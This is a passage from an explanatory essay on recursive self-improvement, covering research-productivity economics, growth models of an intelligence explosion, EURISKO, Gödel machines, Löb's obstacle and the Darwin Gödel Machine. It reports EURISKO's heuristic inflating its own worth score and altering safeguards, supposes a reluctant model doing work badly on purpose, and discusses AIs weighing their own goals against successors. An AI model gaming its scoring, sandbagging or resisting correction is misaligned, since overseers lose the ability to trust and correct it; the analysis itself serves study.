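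Faster programming also did little for the problems that eventually held the laboratory back, such as keeping its staff and persuading outsiders to use NLS. Its programmers had tested the system mainly on themselves, and they were experts willing to practise. They typed commands with one hand on a five-key device, pressing several keys at once, and used the mouse with the other. This was fast once learned but slower than an ordinary keyboard for a newcomer, which is how a competency trap begins. The designers at Xerox PARC kept the mouse and made their computers easy for beginners. In his 1986 history, Engelbart was still urging people to change their skills to suit the new tools.

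## The chip industry and the mathematics of compounding research

Engelbart's laboratory relied on faster and faster computers made by other companies. Those companies had their own improvement loop, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on earlier ones. Design software places a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, and simulates the result so engineers can find mistakes before a factory makes the chip. Faster chips run this software faster, which helps engineers design the next generation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the chip industry as an example of a feedback loop that existed long before AI companies had one.

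The industry, unlike the laboratory, kept its customers and its funding. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years for almost half a century, a pattern called Moore's law. If better chips had made engineers much better at improving chips, the doublings should have sped up.

### More researchers for the same growth

Even that steady pace took more and more work. Nicholas Bloom, who also led the experiment in the Indian mills, measured the increase with three other economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Moore's law implies growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. If 1,000 researchers once produced that growth and it now takes 18,000, research productivity has fallen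 to an eighteenth of what it was.

Counting researchers would be difficult, so the economists start from spending. For the US economy as a whole, they divide investment in research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of highly educated people the money could have hired, so a rise in salaries isn't counted as a rise in research.

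Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version of their study (2017), they estimated that research productivity in chips fell by an average of 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and by a similar amount in research on cancer and heart disease.

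Research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy, by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23. If new fields, such as electric power and then the semiconductor, had made up for older fields running short of ideas, productivity across the economy would have held steady.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects that exponential growth is odd to expect. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times denser. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first. If it took 18 times as many researchers, each would add more than a million times as many transistors as a researcher in the 1970s.

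Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, suggesting that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. But percentage growth is the right measure for the argument about self-improving AI. Chalmers's version requires each system to be at least a fixed percentage more intelligent than its maker, and this kind of progress now takes more research effort than it used to.

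One likely reason is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Another is that they have more to learn before they can add anything, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) called the burden of knowledge. In 2009 he found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing.

An AI could avoid much of this burden. Once a model has learned chip design, every copy of it has that skill, while each human engineer has to start from the beginning. But copying does not make easy ideas less scarce. The philosopher David Thorstad and the AI researcher François Chollet both include diminishing returns to research among their arguments against an intelligence explosion.

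### The growth equation

Charles Jones had published an equation for this kind of progress in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it to explain recent models of self-improving AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as the density of chips or the efficiency of a program, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising.
- L is the number of researchers.
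- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate or get in the way of each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed staff can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If it is more than 0, their percentage growth slows down as the technology advances.

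Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4. Doubling the staff then speeds up progress by 62%. With a fixed staff, each doubling of the technology cuts the percentage growth rate by 24%. If A, L and δ all start at 1, the solution is A = (1 + 0.4t)^2.5. A rises without limit, but eventually more slowly than any growing exponential.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, each as well as a human researcher. Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The effective number of researchers is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this in place of L gives:

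dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen from 0.6 to 1.3. An exponent above 1 means that the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves. If C stays at 1, A becomes infinite at time 3.33.

| Time | Fixed staff | Exponential growth, for comparison | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 20 | 2,150 |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the fixed-staff and AI-labour columns, but progress adds only to the AI workforce. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to rule out explosive growth, which in this model depends on whether λ is greater than β.

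In the same equation, growth is steady when the technology grows λ/β times as fast as the staff. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and the number of researchers by about 6.8%, so λ/β is roughly 5, well above the 1 needed for an explosion. That may be too high, since it attributes the contribution of better tools to the researchers. But it suggests why the industry's loop did not lead to an explosion. Better chips improved engineers' tools but did not replace engineers, so companies had to hire more people to keep up the pace.

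The A in the AI-labour column measures efficiency, so a value of 2,150 means that the same computers can do the work of 2,150 times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But many efficient AI workers might still do badly at tasks with no clear way to score the results.

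*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in AI efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so more AI labour cannot fully make up for a shortage of people to do the tasks AI cannot do.

Modelling intelligence directly would require a scale for it, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. But a fixed rise in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by those odds.

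### Why improvement in rounds changes the result

The vertical asymptote depends on the unrealistic assumption that every gain in efficiency speeds up research instantly. In practice, researchers have to turn an idea into a working system before that system can help them. Ord therefore models improvement as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time.

The next table recalculates the AI-labour example in this way. The AI researchers work throughout each round at the efficiency they had when the round began.

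| Time | Rounds of length 1 | Rounds of length ½ | Instant feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 21 |
| 3 | 11 | 26 | 2,150 |
| 4 | 35 | 168 | past the asymptote |

Growth is still faster than exponential, but it has no asymptote at time 3.33. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no formula for the size of the gains can produce an asymptote. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

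The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the research behind it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total.

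A lower limit on the generation time changes this. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast. From then on growth is exponential but still fast, with 12 doublings a year multiplying speed by 4,096.

Growth may also fail to reach an asymptote even if each round is shorter than the last. Ord proves that growth reaches one only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … years) grows without limit, so even enormous gains will not produce an asymptote. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough to produce one.

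This makes explosive growth harder to recognise from data. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, which in the simple equation implies an asymptote ahead. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never reach an asymptote. Ord also warns against inferring an explosion from returns measured over a short period, because later rounds might behave differently.

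Ord thinks a lower limit on the generation time is likely. He describes a plausible course in which AI progress speeds up as machines take over the research, continues at a much faster exponential rate and eventually levels off. He does not find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of change every year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit with a different model. He follows a small gain through a development cycle and calculates the ratio of the help it gives to later research to the increase in difficulty. If this ratio is above 1, gains amplify from one cycle to the next. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, more staff or money can speed up the amplification, but only up to a factor of 1.5 per cycle. Going faster would take a shorter cycle or a higher ratio. Burtsev also shows that companies that share improvements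 can form a self-amplifying industry even if none of them could sustain the process alone.

### How long a round takes

Ord's result makes generation time one of the clearest differences between people, organisations and AI systems. The table combines his rough figures for AI and chip manufacturing with examples from earlier cases.

| Loop | Time for one round | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
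| People: embryo selection | about 25 years | A child has to grow up and train before doing research |
| Organisation: Engelbart's laboratory | 2 to 3 years between computers | Grants and the machines on sale |
| Chip industry: new way of printing chips | decades | New physics, equipment and factories |
| AI: better pretraining | months | Experiments and a long training run |
| AI: better scaffold | seconds | Writing and running some code |

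Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. The chip entry is for finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest details on a chip. Ordinary doublings of chip density took about two years because engineers could improve existing methods in the meantime.

The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent might rewrite its scaffold hundreds of times in a day, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects such an agent to run out of useful changes quickly. Developing a better model takes months, and developing better chips takes longer. An AI company runs several of these loops at once, so its progress could speed up sharply when a fast loop starts to work and slow down again when only the slower loops still produce large improvements.

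Efficiency gains could shorten each round. If each model made the next one slightly faster to train, the generation time would keep falling. Ord says that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered this possibility in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Neither they nor Ord expects the generation time to fall forever.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

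In the AI-labour example, computing power stayed the same while the number of AI researchers rose without limit. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model. If two laboratories each have enough computing power for ten large experiments, the one with a million AI researchers might not progress much faster than the one with a thousand.

Economists would use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. If researchers can get by with fewer experiments by choosing or designing them better, the two are substitutes and σ is above 1. If every promising idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, they are complements and σ is below 1.

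Suppose σ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1 with equal weight. Increasing the number of researchers tenfold then raises effective research effort only to 1.8, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 2. With λ at 0.7, progress at any given level of technology could be at most 62% faster than with the original staff. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, and growth would slow much as it does in the fixed-staff column.

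In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If a company responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests it can substitute computing power for employees. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

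In the basic model, σ is 2.58, which means that when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This would allow explosive growth if λ is greater than β, as in the AI-labour example.

Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Calculations became cheaper, but the biggest models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

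If σ is below 1, the model allows an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed human staff could eventually produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Whether an explosion is plausible therefore depends on which model is right.

Some evidence favours the model with large experiments. If the basic model were correct, accounting for the size of the biggest models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. However, the large-experiment model depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. The exact fraction matters less than whether it changed over the years, which nobody outside the companies knows.

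Eth and Davidson's report is part of a line of work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, that is more optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better AI software could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for making more chips. The two loops with the higher figures depend on new equipment and factories, so each round of improvement probably takes longer.

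Computing power can also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere causes growth to reach a vertical asymptote within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

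The six-year figure is best read as a warning of very fast growth, because Ord's result rules out a literal asymptote unless generation times shrink towards zero. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated. It still shows that arguments that assume a fixed supply of computing power may fail once AI earns enough to buy more.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the software loop without settling how easily labour can replace experiments. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Research effort and AI software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year in recent years, so they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the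 loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. The estimate rests on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive, after a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high for that period. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

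A shortage of computing power could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that many improvements in AI software give their full benefit only in very large models. If companies could no longer afford larger training runs, software progress might slow too. Other improvements have a low ceiling. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

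In a joint paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call their own estimates of σ inconclusive. The paper suggests that an AI company could learn more by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI researchers in place of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

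## EURISKO and the Gödel machine

The growth equations assume that AI researchers keep finding improvements, but a program that can edit its own code still has to work out which edits to make. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University around 1980, changed its own rules by trial and error. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Both designs give a program access to all of its own code. EURISKO's gains ran out, and the Gödel machine has remained largely theoretical.

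### How EURISKO changed its own rules

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. By altering and combining its concepts, AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), its share of useful concepts then fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics suited sets better than numbers, and it had no way to find new heuristics.

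Lenat treated heuristics as one more kind of concept. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes storing each heuristic as a record with labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and its worth, which was scored from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic could alter any record, including its own or another heuristic's.

One cycle began with a heuristic called H12, which had often been useful. EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything with a good record, so it added generalising H12 to its task list. H12's quick test for possible relevance joined several conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12, but a fuller test showed that it was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each only some chance of being followed and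 recorded the results. One of them, a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

This was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because a failed edit made EURISKO slightly better at choosing later edits. But it had learned to avoid only one type of bad edit.

### Two wins at Traveller

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

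EURISKO ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost about 15 ships and sank five, but the opponent had started with only 20. EURISKO also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

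The fleet won the 1981 US championship. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. Many of its old design rules were now useless, but a more general one, to choose nearly extreme designs, still worked.

Lenat took part in EURISKO's self-improvement. Each morning he reviewed its overnight results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and said that neither could have won alone.

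Lenat is also the source for nearly everything published about the matches, and he did not report running the same search with the heuristics frozen. The wins therefore don't show how much EURISKO gained from changing its own rules. Better evidence comes from his simulation of evolving animals, which hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly once heuristics guided the mutations, for example by making an animal that fought less well more alert to predators. Learned rules clearly helped with the task, but the experiment does not show that EURISKO was getting better at learning them.

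### What EURISKO did with access to its own code

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could also alter any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code out of their reach. EURISKO's access to its own scoring had made it worse at telling good changes from bad ones, so it could improve only if he restricted that access.

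On another occasion, EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics. Fortunately, this heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first deleted.

Lenat also made the code that chose EURISKO's tasks editable, so that the program could improve it. He reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", partly because EURISKO did not know enough about programming.

EURISKO occasionally succeeded in making small improvements to its own code. Lenat wrote it in Lisp, which has two tests of equality. EQUAL checks whether two lists have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster, checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. Most of the replacements were mistakes, because two separate lists can have the same contents, but a few made the program faster.

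### Why the gains ran out

After about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO had considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 useful heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown admitted that discovering heuristics was much harder than expected. They traced the difficulty to the way the programs represented knowledge.

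AM explored mathematical ideas by editing short Lisp programs that tested whether something was an example of a concept. The test for a "set of sets", for instance, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits to short programs often produce something meaningful. But as AM's concepts built on one another, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits rarely made sense.

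At first, small edits to heuristics did not often produce good ones, because some heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years, Lenat divided these blocks of code among more and more specialised slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then often produced good heuristics. EURISKO could propose new slots itself, and added about one for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat did most of this restructuring, which improved EURISKO's ability to improve itself more than any other change.

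While building a successor to EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Haase identified another reason that discovery programs stall (*Discovery Systems*, 1987). A discovery program has to be able to build further concepts from the ones it discovers. AM got from sets to numbers with a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that any list of five things became TTTTT. CANONIZE worked by recognising a few simple changes to lists, and it could do nothing further with rows of identical letters. AM never used CANONIZE again. Lenat, rather than AM, recognised the rows of letters as numbers.

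These explanations are plausible, but researchers did little to test them. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. Outsiders now have a better chance of doing those studies. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023.

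### The bootstrap fallacy

After decades of learning programs that stalled at a disappointingly low level, some AI researchers concluded that no machine could keep improving itself without limit. They called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) finds it ironic that the programs they cite most often, AM and EURISKO, are the ones that came closest to succeeding.

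Hall gives several arguments for their view. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Faster brains would only get them to the same ceiling sooner. Any learner also needs built-in assumptions about what to look for. Strong assumptions let it learn quickly but restrict what it can learn, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search. On this view, any learner fast enough to be useful must have a limited range.

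Like AM, evolution builds on its earlier results and faces more possibilities as those results become more complex. It still progressed beyond single-celled life, which suggests that a growing number of possibilities doesn't always stop progress.

Hall is most persuaded by the example of science. A single scientist forgets, ages and dies, but the scientific community keeps discovering things that human brains did not evolve to understand, and there is no obvious limit to what it can discover. If an AI could do what one scientist does, a large group of such AIs could do what the community does.

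This is a good reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it does not show that improvement would be fast. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping progress at a steady percentage rate takes more and more researchers. Science has also managed without access to the code of the brains that produce it, relying on new people, better instruments and experiments that can prove a popular idea wrong. EURISKO had a simulator to test its fleets, but much of its other work depended on its own worth scores and on Lenat.

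### A machine that proves its changes are worthwhile

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is good. Part of the program acts in the world to earn reward, a number measuring how well it is doing. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its complete source code, the available information about its surroundings, and how to calculate the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

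The proof searcher runs many small programs that derive theorems from these axioms. One of them may propose new code for any part of the machine, including the proof searcher itself. The machine switches to the new code only once it finds a proof that switching now will bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search, and it then does so immediately.

The design is clever because it compares a rewrite with continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected reward from 100 to 105, but searching for longer would raise it to 110, because a better rewrite will probably turn up soon. The required statement is then false, so if the axioms are sound, the machine cannot prove it and will keep searching.

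According to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, whenever a Gödel machine rewrites itself, doing so at that moment has a higher expected reward than waiting for an alternative. The machine therefore can't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one it could expect to find. But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite it can prove worthwhile, and the result depends on how good the axioms are.

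Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with methods that search through all possible code for something provably better, and considers such methods infeasible in practice. A standard search of this type gives a program of n bits about 1/2ⁿ of the available time. Suppose the shortest program that can find a useful proof is 200 bits long, or 25 typed characters. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the search.

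A more intelligent search could find proofs much sooner. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists mathematics among the abilities that now make recursive self-improvement seem plausible. But skill at mathematics doesn't supply the missing axioms. Whether a language model with different weights would give better medical advice depends on facts about patients and diseases, which nobody can derive from a description of the model's code.

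Improvements that make a program faster without changing its results are easier to prove, but the possible speedup is limited. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average, however it is rewritten. Yampolskiy likewise treats the limits of computation as a constraint on recursive self-improvement. Gödel's theorem also implies that some real improvements may have no proof, which is one reason later self-editing agents test their changes instead.

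### Why a system cannot simply trust its own logic

Proof creates another difficulty if the new version will also make decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). *What are tiling agents?* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The agent needs a reason to trust that all these versions will keep to its goals.

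The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a system of logic that includes arithmetic, and let S be any statement. Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. Most mathematicians believe that whatever their axioms prove is true, but T can prove this about itself only for statements it can prove anyway.

The argument then runs as follows.

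1. A parent system acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a more capable child that would follow the same rule and also use T.
3. It can't check each of the child's future actions, because the child will think of plans that the parent has not.
4. It therefore tries a general argument: the child will act only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe.
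5. To use this argument, it must prove in T, for every possible action, "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe".
6. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound system cannot do this, so the parent can't complete the argument and does not build the child.

The same problem applies to the parent's own future decisions. It will still make them by proof in T, and it cannot now prove that all of them will be safe.

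One remedy is to give the parent an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. The parent can then approve a child that uses plain T, but the child lacks the extra axiom and can't approve a grandchild that uses T. A parent with 100 such axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, could begin a line of 100 descendants, but each would have a weaker logic than its maker, whereas Good's argument depends on successors that are stronger than their makers.

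Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also explored ways to avoid the decline, but these had flaws. A system that trusts its successors too easily may put off a task forever, because every version can prove that a later one will do it.

Another remedy is to accept less than certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their goals from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

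People trust their future selves without proof, and EURISKO changed itself without proving anything. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle to guaranteed safety, not to self-improvement. But small risks add up over many changes. If each change independently has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a system's goals, the chance that at least one of 1,000 changes does so is 63%. Saved copies of the system would help only if the corrupted version were willing to restore one, or if someone else could.

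### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to build a more capable version of itself might decide not to. People worry that an AI more capable than they are could have different goals and harm them, and an AI that built a more capable AI would be taking the same risk.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it stays as it is, 90% if it modifies itself and the improved version shares its goals, and nothing if the improved version does not. It should modify itself only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the improved version will share its goals.

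Many improvements are much less risky than this. Faster hardware or a better search tool doesn't change a model's weights, so it is less likely to affect the model's goals. An AI could also change a copy of itself and study how the copy behaved, although a capable copy might hide its goals. Salib's argument is strongest for large changes to the weights, which may also bring the largest gains.

Competition could make it pointless for an AI to refuse to improve itself. If a rival is going to build a more capable AI anyway, an AI that stays the same might expect to achieve only 10% of what it wants. It would then need to be only about 11% confident in its successor to build it. Conitzer says people at a 2026 AI safety meeting compared companies and countries to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each would do better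 by starting. Some attendees rejected the comparison.

An AI may also have no objection. When Conitzer asked one to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, the AI got quite "excited" about trying various improvements. But the small model was far less capable than the AI, so it posed little threat to it. A company can also train a new model whether or not the current one approves, although a reluctant model helping with the work might do it badly on purpose.

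People can be just as wary of changes to their own values. A mother might refuse a pill that would make her a brilliant scientist but indifferent to her children, even if she knew she would not regret taking it. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin found in 2008 that young adults were less willing to take drugs to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than to improve abilities such as memory.

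Yet people also choose changes that they expect will alter what they care about, such as having a child or moving to another country. They can't prove they will still approve of the choice afterwards, but they can talk to others who have made it. The first AI to make a major change to its own weights would have nobody to ask, unless it tried the change on copies of itself first.

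## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that edit their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile, but such proofs are almost never available for useful changes to an AI system. Researchers from the University of British Columbia, the company Sakana AI and other institutions dropped this requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Their program edits a copy of its own code, tests the copy on programming problems and keeps it if it still works.

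The program is a coding agent, meaning a language model with a scaffold that lets it open files, run commands and write code. The researchers started it with a deliberately basic scaffold, which had one tool for running commands and another that could change a file only by rewriting the whole file.

### One round of the loop

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps an archive of all the agents so far that can still edit code, and picks one.
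2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem it failed to solve. It then proposes one general improvement, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. **Make the change.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test the new agent.** It tries 10 programming problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents may get another 140.
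5. **Keep it.** Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system picks parents at random, with odds proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of problems the agent solved, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the problems and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20% and also has none. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

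The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive because some changes help only in combination with later ones, just as a mill's defect records and daily meetings help only when used together. Two of the changes that led to its best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score at first.

### What the agent gained

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

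Any programmer would recognise the changes. The agent gave itself tools to view part of a file and to replace a few lines without rewriting the rest. It also began making several attempts at each problem and using a model to pick the best. The leading open-source agent built by people, using the same language model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench problems, so the system had brought a very basic agent up to the level human developers had already reached. On Polyglot, the improved agent did much better than Aider, a popular hand-built agent.

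SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws matter less when comparing two agents that use the same model, since both would benefit from anything the model remembered. But they make the 50% score a poor guide to how well the agent would do on new problems.

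The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts switched off. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 problems that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

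The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative, because it allows improvement without recursion. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The other 11 points apparently came from letting improved agents make the later edits. This is a modest amount of recursive self-improvement, though far more than EURISKO achieved by learning which edits to avoid.

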